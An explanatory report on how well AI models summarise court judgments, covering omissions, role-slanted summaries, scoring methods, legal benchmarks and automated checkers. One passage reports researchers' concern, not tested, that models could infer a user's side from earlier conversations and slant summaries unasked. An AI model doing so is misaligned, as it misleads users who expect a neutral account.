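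The models also drew mostly on the beginning and end of a judgment, whereas the human summaries showed no such pattern. Coverage tended to be lower when the important arguments came later on average, but the correlations across the full set were weak (-0.14 to -0.21), so position explains less than 5% of the variation in the scores. The scientific articles showed no consistent effect.

General instructions about what to include did little. Elaraby and Litman told four of the eight models they tested to emphasise the key arguments. Two of them improved modestly on the judgments, and in some other tests coverage fell. All eight models date from 2024 and are small, with no more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so today's best models would probably score higher. But Dou and colleagues gave larger models a definition of every checklist item, and they still left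 out a great deal. A good specification gives a reviewer something to check the summary against, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

### Summaries written for one side

A specification should also say who the summary is for, although this can bias what the summary includes. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court for readers in different legal roles. Half of the decisions were criminal cases and half were private disputes. Each model summarised every decision four times, for a total of 1,600 summaries.

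For criminal cases, the prompts told the model to act as a judge, a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, or gave it no role. For private disputes, lawyers for the plaintiff and the respondent replaced the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. The judge's prompt told the model to be impartial, and the prosecutor's told it to consider evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires of prosecutors. The other lawyers' prompts asked for arguments that supported the client, supporting facts, and answers to likely counterarguments.

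In a preliminary test, another model rated o1's summaries for bias from 0 to 10, based on what they left out compared with expert summaries from a Swiss law blog. Summaries for judges scored about 6.5. Those for defence, plaintiff and respondent lawyers scored only about half a point higher, so most of the omissions had little to do with the reader's role.

In the main study, models listed the facts and steps of reasoning in each decision, marked which ones helped a given side, and checked whether each summary included them. Summaries for defence, plaintiff and respondent lawyers were longer than those for judges or for no role, but contained fewer of the facts. o1's summaries averaged 670 words for defence lawyers and 337 for no role.

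The researchers measured how far the summaries favoured one side by subtracting the share of unfavourable facts included from the share of favourable ones. In criminal cases, the defence lawyers' summaries leaned towards the defence by 1.2 or 4.1 percentage points, depending on which model did the marking. The prosecutors' summaries also leaned towards the defence, by 0.1 or 1.9 points. In private disputes, the plaintiff's and respondent's summaries differed by 1.6 or 2.5 points in the expected direction. These shifts are small, and in criminal cases the summaries with no assigned role leaned towards the defence by nearly 5 points, more than the defence lawyers' own. The reasoning included in the summaries differed more, by about 7 points between defence and prosecution, but showed no consistent pattern in private disputes.

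Human readers noticed a much larger difference. Three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten of the cases. They judged all of o1's defence summaries, but fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries, to be favourable to the defence. Only five of the ten cases were criminal, and agreement among the readers was moderate at best. Even so, the contrast suggests that much of the slant lies in order and emphasis, which counting facts doesn't measure.

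The defence lawyers' prompt asked for arguments on one side, so a slanted summary partly shows that the model followed instructions. Cho and colleagues worry that models will begin to infer a user's role from earlier conversations and slant summaries without being asked, but they didn't test this. For now, a litigator who tells a model "I act for the landlord" before asking for a summary risks getting something closer to a brief than a summary. It is probably safer to ask for a neutral summary that includes the facts and reasoning most damaging to the client.

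### A specification for each reader

The specification should also include the current status of the case, any dissent, and the limits of the ruling, which the checklist omits or only partly covers. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the reliability of a legal claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the proceedings and the status of the source. A court that refuses to dismiss a claim at the outset has usually decided only that the plaintiff's allegations would be enough to support the claim if true. A dissent is the opinion of a judge who disagreed with the result, so a summary that presents it as the holding misstates the law. The limits of the ruling include any questions the court chose not to decide.

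| | Litigator | Journalist | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | The holding with all its conditions, and paragraph numbers | Who won, what the court ordered and why | What the decision means for someone who rents a home |
| Dispositive facts | All of them, including those that hurt the client | Those without which the headline would mislead, with findings kept apart from allegations | The conditions as questions, such as "Did you send a written demand?" |
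| Status | Court, stage of the case, and any appeal, suspension or later ruling | Whether the order is in force today and what happens next | Whether the decision could still change, and any deadline for acting |
| Dissent | Who dissented, on which point and why | The vote and the main disagreement | Usually nothing, because a reader could mistake it for the law |
| Limits | Questions left open, and facts that would set another case apart | Which people or situations the ruling does not cover | Who cannot rely on it |

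All three summaries of the deposit case should mention the demand and the suspension. Another tenant should also know that the appeal may change the result, but that she should send her written demand without waiting for the appeal, because the statute requires one.

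## Measuring accuracy and omission

Most tests of a summariser compare its summary with a reference, usually an expert's summary of the same case. The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. Two tests that share the 26-item checklist produced best scores of 16.5 and 59.1 out of 100, and much of that difference comes from how the summaries were marked.

### Word overlap

ROUGE, a long-established automatic measure, counts the words two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

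Suppose the reference for the deposit case contains the sentence "The landlord must pay the penalty because the tenant sent a written demand." One program writes, "The landlord must pay the penalty although the tenant sent no written demand." This is false, but it shares 11 of its 13 words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 85%. Another program's sentence, "He owes her 3,600, since she had asked for it in a letter," is true but scores 8%, because the only word it shares with the reference is "a".

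Heddaya and colleagues tested whether such scores agree with the judgment of people who know some law. They used 622 US Supreme Court opinions, with the official syllabuses as references. The summarisers included Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model that they had trained further on 5,455 other opinions and syllabuses, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4 Turbo, which received only a prompt. Mistral scored higher on ROUGE-2, with 23.0 to GPT-4 Turbo's 19.2, and slightly higher on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words.

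The researchers then paid second- and third-year law students to read opinions, each with five summaries: one from each model, the official syllabus, Westlaw's summary, and one from Oyez, a free website about the court. The students didn't know where each summary came from. They ranked the summaries on including relevant information, leaving out irrelevant information, clarity, and professional style, and they counted false statements.

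The students mostly preferred GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, even to the official syllabuses, although the summaries averaged 321 words and the syllabuses 750. The students found at least one error in about 20% of Mistral's summaries. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries did about as well as the syllabuses on factual accuracy.

Some of Mistral's errors were serious. In a challenge to a law school's admissions policy, it described the rejected applicant as Black, but the opinion implies that he was white and that the policy favoured other groups. In a death penalty case, it reported that a federal trial court had ruled for the prisoner and struck down the Texas scheme, but that court had rejected all his arguments. GPT-4 Turbo's errors were subtler. In a case about a protester's flag, it wrote that the Supreme Court rejected the state's interest in preserving the flag as a symbol, but the court had assumed the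 interest was valid and still ruled against the state.

ROUGE is still somewhat useful as a rough measure of coverage. Its rankings correlated with the students' rankings at 0.54 to 0.57 for relevant information, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was about zero for clarity and negative for leaving out irrelevant material, probably because longer summaries share more words with a long reference. Heddaya and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, grade the summaries. Its grades matched the students' rankings somewhat better than ROUGE did on clarity, but no better on relevant information.

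The study was small, with 57 readings of 33 cases and ten errors found in Mistral's summaries. The students ranked the summaries by completeness without listing what was missing, so a summary could omit a fact that decided the case and still rank first.

### Precision, recall and F1

A better method is to break both summaries into separate facts and match them by meaning. Suppose the reference has 20 facts, the summary states 15, and 12 of them match:

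- Precision (matches as a share of the summary's facts) = 12 / 15 = 80%
- Recall (matches as a share of the reference's facts) = 12 / 20 = 60%
- F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.69, or 69%

F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. If a summary consists of one correct fact out of the 20 it should include, its precision is 100% and its recall is 5%. The ordinary average of the two is 52.5%, but the F1 is less than 10%.

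Eight facts in the reference have no match, which usually means that the summary omits them. The three unmatched facts in the summary could be fabrications, misstatements, or true facts that the expert left out. A misstatement lowers both measures. If the summary gives the penalty as 1,200, for example, it contains a wrong figure and lacks the right one.

### Weighted recall

Ordinary recall weights every fact equally. Suppose two of the 20 facts in the deposit case, the late registration and the written demand, decided the outcome. Summary A states both facts and 10 others, while Summary B omits both but states 12 others. Both summaries have a recall of 60%, but Summary B would be useless to another tenant.

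One remedy is to give the important facts more weight. If each dispositive fact counts as 5 and each of the other 18 counts as 1, the total is 2 × 5 + 18 = 28. The weighted recall is then:

- Summary A: (2 × 5 + 10) / 28 = 71%
- Summary B: 12 / 28 = 43%

The weight of 5 is arbitrary, and it doesn't always put the better summary first. A summary with all 18 ordinary facts and neither dispositive one scores 18 / 28, or 64%. A summary with both dispositive facts and seven ordinary ones scores 17 / 28, or 61%. A larger weight would reverse that result, but it is simpler to report the dispositive facts separately, as "2 of 2" or "0 of 2", next to ordinary recall. None of the benchmarks below gives dispositive facts a larger weight or reports them separately.

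### Gavel-Ref

Dou and colleagues score summaries with a method they call Gavel-Ref, which uses a language model as the evaluator. For every item on the checklist, the model extracts what the program's summary and the expert's each contain, with the supporting text, and then compares the two.

Items with a single value, such as the filing date, get 1 for a full match, 0.5 if one version contains everything in the other and more, and 0 otherwise. For items that are lists, such as the court's rulings, the evaluator pairs up the entries that mean the same thing. Gavel-Ref then pools the values from all the items to calculate precision, recall and F1, and uses the F1 as the checklist score. Because of the pooling, an item with ten values counts ten times as much as an item with one, so a long procedural history can outweigh the fact that decided the case.

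The overall score has two smaller parts. The residual score is the F1 for facts outside the checklist. The style score measures how closely the writing resembles the expert's in reading level, order, sentence structure, layout and citations. The formula is:

Overall score = 0.9 × [(1 − r) × checklist score + r × residual score] + 0.1 × style score

Here r is the share of the expert's summary that falls outside the checklist. On average r is 11%, so the checklist score makes up about 80% of the total and the other two parts about 10% each.

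Dou and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 civil rights cases, with 20 cases at each of five lengths from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. They chose mostly cases filed in 2025 to reduce the risk that the cases were in the models' training data. The table gives the checklist results for the six commercial models and for the best and worst of the six open-weight models.

| Summary by | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average words |
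|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 476 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.4 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 559 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 56.3 | 695 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 55.3 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 54.7 | 943 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.3 | 49.4 | 53.8 | 712 |
| GPT-oss 20B (best open-weight) | 61.5 | 49.2 | 52.8 | 391 |
| Gemma3 27B (worst open-weight) | 64.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 | 270 |
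| Human experts | – | – | – | 885 |

The F1 figures are a little lower than those calculated from the precision and recall beside them, presumably because each is an average of the F1 scores for individual cases.

The checklist figures are safer to use than the overall scores, which the paper reports inconsistently. Its text gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an overall score of 51.0 and its results chart gives 55.4, though the model ranks first either way. The chart is probably right, because the formula gives about 55 when applied to the model's average checklist, residual and style scores (59.1, 7.3 and 71.0).

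The best residual score was only 17.3, for GPT-4.1, so models and experts rarely chose the same facts outside the checklist.

On the checklist, the five best models did well on basic case information, the legal foundation and the judge's name, with average matching scores above 0.6 out of 1. They scored between about 0.4 and 0.5 on court rulings, decrees and the factual basis, which would include the tenant's written demand. They scored below 0.2 on related cases, settlements and monitoring, though few of the cases had reached a settlement. More than half of the 100 cases concerned immigration or the powers of a president or governor, and many were still in progress, so the test provides little evidence of how well models summarise settled lawsuits.

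The scoring is imprecise. When three human annotators listed the checklist items in the same expert summary, their lists scored 83.6 against one another on average. GPT-5's lists scored 72.2 against the human lists, and the best open-weight evaluator's scored 69.2. The annotators had started from GPT-5's lists and corrected them, which probably raised GPT-5's score. A difference of two or three points between summarisers may therefore be due only to noise in the extraction.

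Style was even harder to measure. The human raters agreed only weakly with one another, and the evaluators hardly agreed with the raters. This has little effect on the overall score, because style makes up only a tenth of it.

### Whether omissions outweigh fabrications

Dou and colleagues infer that omission is the more common failure from the gap between precision and recall. Ten of the 12 models had higher precision than recall, nearly all by 10 points or more. This evidence is weaker than it looks because both measures compare the model's choices with those of one expert.

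One of their examples is the case of a Palestinian woman in immigration detention in Texas. The expert's summary stops on 1 July 2025, before the district judge ruled on whether to release her. The summaries by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both include the judge's 16 July decision to send the matter back to a magistrate judge to consider new issues. A reader would want to know this, but including it can lower a model's precision because it isn't in the expert's summary. The expert also gives deadlines of 7 and 10 July for the parties' objections and responses. Gemini's summary omits them, which can lower its recall, even though the deadlines had passed by 16 July.

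The share of unmatched content is therefore only an upper limit on the error rate. About a third of the values in Gemini's summaries had no match in the expert's. If the evaluator matched them correctly, at most that third were fabricated or misstated, and probably far fewer. Some of the apparent omissions are also just different choices about what to include.

The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often Gemini's summaries included too little or too much about an item. According to a chart caption, the summaries left something out about the typical item in 70% of the cases where the expert covered it, and added something extra in 59% of all cases. The text gives 76.5% for missing content and 26.5% for extra content. Missing content is more common in both sets, but the gap is much smaller in the caption's figures.

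Length explains part of the gap between precision and recall. On the shortest cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision was 63.4 and its recall was 63.6, and its summaries were nearly as long as the experts'. On the longest cases, its precision rose to 68.1 and its recall fell to 47.9, with summaries less than half as long as the experts'. Five of the six commercial models had a recall at least as high as their precision on the shortest cases, so the lower recall that Dou and colleagues describe appears mainly as cases get longer. Their prompt may have contributed, since it asked for a summary "without being excessively long or overly detailed".

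Longer summaries don't necessarily solve the problem. On the longest cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 767 words and Gemini 2.5 Pro 560. Both could take in the whole record, but GPT-4.1's recall was only 39.8. Facts outside the checklist made up 18% of its summaries over all 100 cases, compared with 11% of the experts'. Across the commercial models, summary length had almost no correlation with overall score.

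Elaraby and Litman's study of Canadian judgments is better evidence on misstatements because it counted them directly. It found far fewer misstatements than omissions. But it tested only small models, and its method starts from the facts in the judgment, so it can't detect fabrications. Together, the two studies are still good evidence that omission is the main weakness of AI summaries of long records, though the Gavel-Ref results don't show this for short cases.

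### A stricter marking scheme

*ExpertLongBench*, the source of the 26-item checklist, produced much lower scores. Ruan and colleagues tested 11 models on 100 civil rights cases that averaged about 114,000 tokens. F1 scores ranged from 2.8 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 16.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which beat the larger GPT-4o by more than three points.

The models were older than most of those in the Gavel-Ref test, but the marking was also much harsher. For recall, a summary gets credit for an item only if it contains everything the expert wrote on that item. For precision, it gets credit only if everything it includes on the item is also in the expert's version. Suppose the expert's factual basis for the deposit case has three facts: the deposit of 1,200, the late registration and the written demand. A summary that includes only the first two gets full credit for precision on that item and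 none for recall. Gavel-Ref would count two matches out of three.

The strict scheme has some appeal for legal work, where a summary that lists two of the three conditions for a claim can be as useless as one that lists none. But it also gives no credit to a summary that includes the demand and the late registration without the size of the deposit. The jump from 16.5 to 59.1 therefore can't be taken to measure progress between the two sets of models.

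Ruan and colleagues also compared how many checklist items the models addressed with how many they got right. Across the benchmark's 11 tasks, which include medical notes and financial reports, models addressed over 67% of the required items, but the best average F1 was 26.8. A summary with an entry under every heading can look complete and still be wrong or incomplete under most of them.

### How lawyers score

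Gavel-Ref and *ExpertLongBench* treat the expert's summary as the standard, so neither test shows how well a second expert would do. In February 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published the *Vals Legal AI Report*, which compares the scores of lawyers and commercial legal tools on seven kinds of work, including summarising documents.

Large law firms supplied the questions and documents, along with ideal answers and lists of points that a good answer should contain. An outside company recruited what the report calls "average" lawyers with the right skills. The lawyers received the same instructions as the AI tools, had two weeks, and didn't know they were part of a study. A language model marked each point as passed or failed, and the score is the percentage of points passed.

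| Respondent | Summarisation score |
|---|---|
| CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | 77.2% |
| Harvey Assistant (Harvey) | 72.1% |
| Oliver (Vecflow) | 62.4% |
| Vincent AI (vLex) | 58.9% |
| Lawyers without AI | 50.3% |

The margins of error are between 3 and 4 points, so CoCounsel's lead over the lawyers is far too large to be chance. But the comparison has weaknesses. Companies could withdraw a product from any task before publication, and LexisNexis withdrew from summarisation after the report was written. At least one participant was also a Vals AI customer.

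The marking may also favour AI tools. A score based on the number of points covered is close to recall, and it rewards thorough summaries. A lawyer who thinks a client wants half a page may lose marks for leaving out points on purpose. The score counts each point equally, so it can't show whether the lawyers dropped the important ones.

Even so, the lawyers' 50.3% helps interpret the other benchmarks. They covered only about half of what the law firms thought a summary should contain, so a second lawyer might also score well below 100 on Gavel-Ref. The students' preference for GPT-4 Turbo over the official syllabuses is another reason not to treat a human summary as perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall of 55.3 is low in absolute terms, but without a second expert's score, nobody can tell how far it is below a professional standard.

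### Newer models

These summarisation scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, appear to have no published results on Gavel-Ref or a comparable test of case summaries. Vals AI's *VLAIR* follow-up, from October 2025, covered legal research rather than summarisation.

Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results* (May 2026) reports more recent results for agents doing legal work in general. Experts list the facts, conclusions and citations that each answer must include, and an agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of the tasks.

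By July, Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 14.2%, on a version run by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester. The model met 93.6% of the individual requirements. The two figures are compatible. If a task had 30 requirements and a model met each one 93.6% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 30 only about 14% of the time.

Vals AI (2026) publishes results for another version. In its table of 19 November, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 5.0% of the tasks and ranked 37th. Scores on different versions aren't directly comparable, so this doesn't mean the newer model is worse.

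None of these tasks specifically tests summarising, but the results suggest that newer models would score much higher than 59.1 on a checklist with partial credit, and that many of their summaries would still omit something an expert considers necessary. An average of 93.6% doesn't show what was missed, which could be a date or the tenant's written demand.

### Dispositive facts

No study appears to have directly measured how often AI summaries omit dispositive facts. *TriBench-Ko* comes closest. It contains correct statements about Korean court decisions, including summaries, and faulty versions made by removing elements that the legal standard required. Three attorneys reviewed the statements, and models then had to decide whether each one was correct.

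Across four kinds of court work, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.93 on items that tested for fabrications but only 0.53 on items that tested for omissions. Random guessing on a yes-or-no test like this one would score about 0.5. The best of the 13 models on omissions, from the Korean company KT, scored 0.61.

In one of the cases, the Korean Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, accepted a summary that gave this conclusion but left out the evidence of incapacity and the court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view. Someone with a similar contract would need to know what evidence had persuaded the court.

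This test measures whether models detect that something is missing from a summary, which also matters for automated checkers. It doesn't measure how often the models would omit the same facts from their own summaries. A model that fails to detect that the evidence of incapacity is missing might still include it in a summary it writes.

Ratings by people with legal training are another partial substitute. In *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), a law expert used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate how well summaries of Indian judgments preserved the most important information. Cho and colleagues asked their readers for a rating from 1 to 7, where a 6 means that the summary "covers nearly all key facts". A summary of the deposit case that omitted only the written demand could reasonably receive a 6.

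*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) looks inside three small language models for signs that they represent legally relevant facts. It leaves to future work the question of whether those signs help explain the errors that experts find in case summaries.

A direct study would not be especially difficult. Lawyers would mark the dispositive facts in a set of judgments, much as the two experts in the *LexPilot* pilot study did for 50 Chinese cases. Several models would summarise the judgments, and other lawyers would check each summary for the marked facts. With 200 judgments and two dispositive facts in each, a loss rate of 10% would have a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points. The study should also include summaries by lawyers for comparison, because a model that lost 10% of these facts would do worse than lawyers who lost 2% but better than lawyers who lost 15%.

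## Checking a summary against its source

Suppose a program summarises the deposit case in one sentence: "The court ordered the landlord to pay the tenant a penalty of 1,200 because he registered her deposit late." This has three faults. The penalty was 3,600, the tenant could win only because she had sent a written demand, and another court has since suspended the order. Each fault takes a different check to find, and the checks work best in this order:

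1. Follow the source link for each statement and read the passage behind it.
2. List what the source establishes, and look for each item in the summary.
3. Find out what has happened in the case since.
4. If there are too many summaries to check this way, check a random sample.

### Following source links

A source link leads from a statement in the summary to the passage cited for it. Here the link for the penalty leads to the court's order, where the figure is 3,600. The reader should also check that the passage supports the whole statement and that the words are the judge's, not a party's.

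Reading the relevant source passage is a better check than asking another model about it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a user study in which people checked AI-generated answers, some of them wrong, using the full document, retrieved passages, or a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People who saw the passages did about as well as those who had the full document, and they worked faster. People who saw the explanation were also quick, but they trusted it too much and made more mistakes.

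If the program corrected the penalty to 3,600, every statement in its sentence would pass this check, but the sentence would still omit the written demand.

### Listing what the source establishes

To find omissions, the reader has to list the judgment's conditions, findings, orders and deadlines, preferably before studying the summary, because a fluent summary can seem complete even when it leaves something out. For the deposit case, the list would include the late registration, the written demand, the rule that a tenant needs both, and the penalty of 3,600. The reader then marks each item as present, partly present or missing in the summary.

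Checking a summary against its source is practical for one judgment but not for the whole record. At 250 words a minute, the 225,000 words of the deposit case would take 15 hours to read. A reasonable compromise is to read the judgment and the orders in full, use the docket to see what else exists, and go through a checklist like the Clearinghouse's. The reader could still miss a fact that appears only in an exhibit they didn't open.

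Language models are surprisingly bad at checking a text for omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer code, then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, although the two texts together averaged only 5,000 tokens. By contrast, the three models tested on finding lines inserted into poems scored nearly 99.5%.

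Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates pieces of text to one another, because a missing line leaves nothing for it to pick out, unlike an inserted one. Their results support this: scores rose by 35.7% on average when they marked where each line was missing. Marking the gaps in a real summary would require already knowing what it lacks.

The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that they may struggle to find a single missing condition. A legal summary is even harder to check, because it leaves out most of the source on purpose and the checker has to decide which omissions matter.

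These models are now old, but some of the difficulty persists in newer ones. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. They recovered missing items only 10 to 15% of the time, and they added about one item to each list that was already complete. A test with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 suggested that stronger models add items more readily but are no better at finding missing ones.

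### Automated checkers for clinical notes

The most detailed evidence on automated checkers, which are second models used to find errors in a summary, comes from medicine. Some doctors use AI "scribes" to turn recorded consultations into clinical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether a checker given both the transcript and the note can find errors. Fox works at Composo, which runs similar checkers commercially.

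The researchers corrected notes against the transcripts, then made flawed copies with one error each. In 293 copies they removed a fact, such as a drug allergy, and in 202 they added or altered one. A checker scored both versions, and the researchers measured how often it gave the flawed copy the lower score, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give a result of 0.5.

Across eight basic designs, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Telling them to look for missing information helped a little, as did asking eight times and combining the answers.

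Even these scores overstate how well the checkers would work in practice, because a real user has no corrected copy for comparison. When the best of the eight designs was given one note at a time, it flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. A checker built on a Gemini model did better, at about 20% and 2%, but it was also much worse at detecting omissions than additions.

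The biggest improvement came from changing the task. Instead of asking whether anything was missing, Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check each one against the note. They did this in two ways:

- **A program with several stages** extracts the facts without seeing the note, grades how serious each one is, and checks them one by one. It flags the note if any critical fact is absent. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones, at $0.45 a note.
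- **A single prompt** tells one model to make the list and do the checking in the same call. It caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, at less than $0.05 a note. Its output is only a score, whereas the program names the missing fact.

Giving a separate verdict on each fact mattered more than having the list. An ordinary checker that received the list but still gave one overall score achieved only about a third of the improvement. Averaging over all the facts also works badly, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the total. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and flawed notes covered 92.9%. A legal checker should therefore report a verdict for each fact, such as "written demand: missing", rather than an overall percentage.

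Both methods did badly when the note repeated the removed fact under another heading. The program caught none of 57 such omissions, and the single prompt caught four. A legal equivalent would be a summary that mentions the tenant's letter in the background section but never explains in its account of the ruling that she needed it. The program was also weak at detecting fabrications, because an invented fact doesn't remove anything from the list. It therefore can't replace the check of source links.

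### What the rates would mean for 1,000 legal summaries

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on legal summaries, so applying its findings to law is an inference. The inference is plausible because the Korean *TriBench-Ko* test found a similar gap between fabrications and omissions. But a court record is far longer than a consultation, and a fact's importance may depend on a statute that the record barely discusses.

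Suppose a publisher has 1,000 summaries, of which 100 have a serious omission. The program would correctly flag about 25 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 24 of the other 900. Reviewing the 49 flagged summaries would be manageable for a person, but 75 faulty summaries would remain among the 951 that passed. The chance that an unflagged summary is faulty would be about 8%, compared with 10% before the check.

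Fox and colleagues also tried both methods on 261 real notes from three commercial scribes, and the rates changed a lot. The table shows each set of rates applied to the same 1,000 summaries.

| Method | Notes used in the test | Omissions caught | Omissions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Edited copies | 25 | 75 | 24 |
| Single prompt | Edited copies | 37 | 63 | 56 |
| Program | Real notes | 52 | 48 | 202 |
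| Single prompt | Real notes | 85 | 15 | 398 |
| Single prompt with a stricter cut-off | Real notes | 32 | 68 | 47 |

Some of the alarms counted as false on real notes may be correct, because a note was treated as complete if an earlier audit had found nothing missing. Even so, a court or publisher that buys a checker can't rely on the seller's error rates. It needs to test the checker on its own summaries, including some that a person has confirmed are complete, and use the results to set the cut-off.

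### A tool for deposition summaries

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) applies the same idea to law but leaves the decisions to a person. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before trial, and the transcript often runs to hundreds of pages. The paper's prototype uses a language model to extract the key facts from the transcript, with page and line numbers for each. The prototype then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in an AI summary.

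The lawyer can use the results to improve one summary or to choose between two. For a single summary, the screen shows the transcript, the summary and the suspected problems side by side. For two summaries, it colours the facts they share and the facts that only one contains, and lists those missing from both. Clicking a citation opens the cited testimony.

The tool also checks citations. In one example, the summary describes a $10 million life insurance policy. The cited testimony gives the amount but doesn't mention life insurance, so the tool marks the citation as insufficient. A lawyer who glanced at the passage and saw the right figure might have accepted the citation.

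Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine public transcripts from civil cases, averaging about 3,760 lines each. They describe a design but report no trial with lawyers and no error rates, so their work doesn't establish whether it helps. Nextpoint, a legal software company where Lewis works, supported the research with a gift.

The main risk is an incomplete list. If the model fails to extract the witness's admission that she never posted a letter, the screen won't show the admission as missing, and the lawyer may feel safer than before. The prototype's designers plan to let lawyers add the legal conditions for the claim to the list by hand, which could reduce this risk. The prototype also treats every fact alike, although its designers hope to let users mark some as vital.

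### Checking what happened later

In the deposit case, a link to the judgment will not show the later suspension. The reader has to check the docket for appeals and later orders, then an up-to-date legal database for later decisions or changes to the statute. The summary should give the date of these checks, because someone may read it a year later.

Asking a chatbot is a poor way to check whether a decision is still good law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law. The models did well on established principles but badly on recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act, and their rate of confident errors peaked at 31.7%. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, warns that AI output may be out of date and tells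 judges to check final material against maintained authoritative sources.

### How many summaries to sample

A publisher with thousands of summaries may not be able to check them all, but it can use a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the error rate. It must first decide what counts as an error, such as a missing dispositive fact or a wrong account of who won.

Suppose 5% of the summaries had such an error. The chance that 60 summaries picked at random would all be free of errors is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. So if a reviewer checks 60 and finds no errors, the publisher can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. The general formula for the limit p after n clean checks is:

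(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

To bring the limit down to 1%, the reviewer needs about 300 summaries without an error. If the sample of 60 contains one error, the limit rises to about 8%.

The calculation holds only for a random sample, not for the newest 60 summaries or the 60 shortest. Even a random sample can miss a problem in a small group. If 50 of 1,000 summaries come from very long records, a sample of 60 will include only about three of them. Summaries of very long records are the most likely to have omissions, so they are worth sampling separately. The publisher also needs a new sample whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

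A low error rate across a collection of summaries doesn't make any particular summary safe to act on. If 1% are wrong, a tenant could still be reading one of the ten wrong summaries in every 1,000.

### How well people check

The sampling formula assumes that the reviewer notices every error, but people miss some. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the replies contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average and only one doctor dealt with all four, although 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

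Fox and colleagues point out that these doctors missed omissions and factual errors at about the same rate. This is some evidence that people, unlike models, don't find omissions harder to catch than factual errors, although the doctors found both hard. The study was small, and the task differed from checking a summary against its source.

Having the source at hand probably helps. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians each reviewed 25 AI summaries of medical documents alongside the originals. Their edits cut the rate of omissions by about 12 percentage points, whether or not they saw automated warnings. The warnings raised the share of omissions that the clinicians found on their own by 9.9 points, but with only three clinicians this could be chance. Fox and colleagues put the clinicians' detection rate in this study at about half, and consider even that optimistic.

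If a reviewer catches only half of the faulty summaries and finds no errors in 60, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, not 5%. A publisher can estimate its reviewers' detection rate by planting a few known errors in the sample.

Links to sources are of little use to readers who don't have time to open them. In *PaperTrail* (2026), participants answered questions about research papers using an AI tool that linked its claims to evidence. They had about 20 minutes, which was too little to check many claims, and one participant said they relied on the AI more because of the deadline.

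People also check less when a correction means more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonus pay for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, so sceptics may be better suited to reviewing AI summaries.

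This tendency to accept what a machine suggests is called automation bias. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether anyone will hold the user to account, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use software to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending, found no sign of over-reliance, and the software had little effect on their decisions. A judge, though, can weigh a risk score against everything else in the file, whereas someone reading a summary may know nothing else about the file and so has less to weigh it against.

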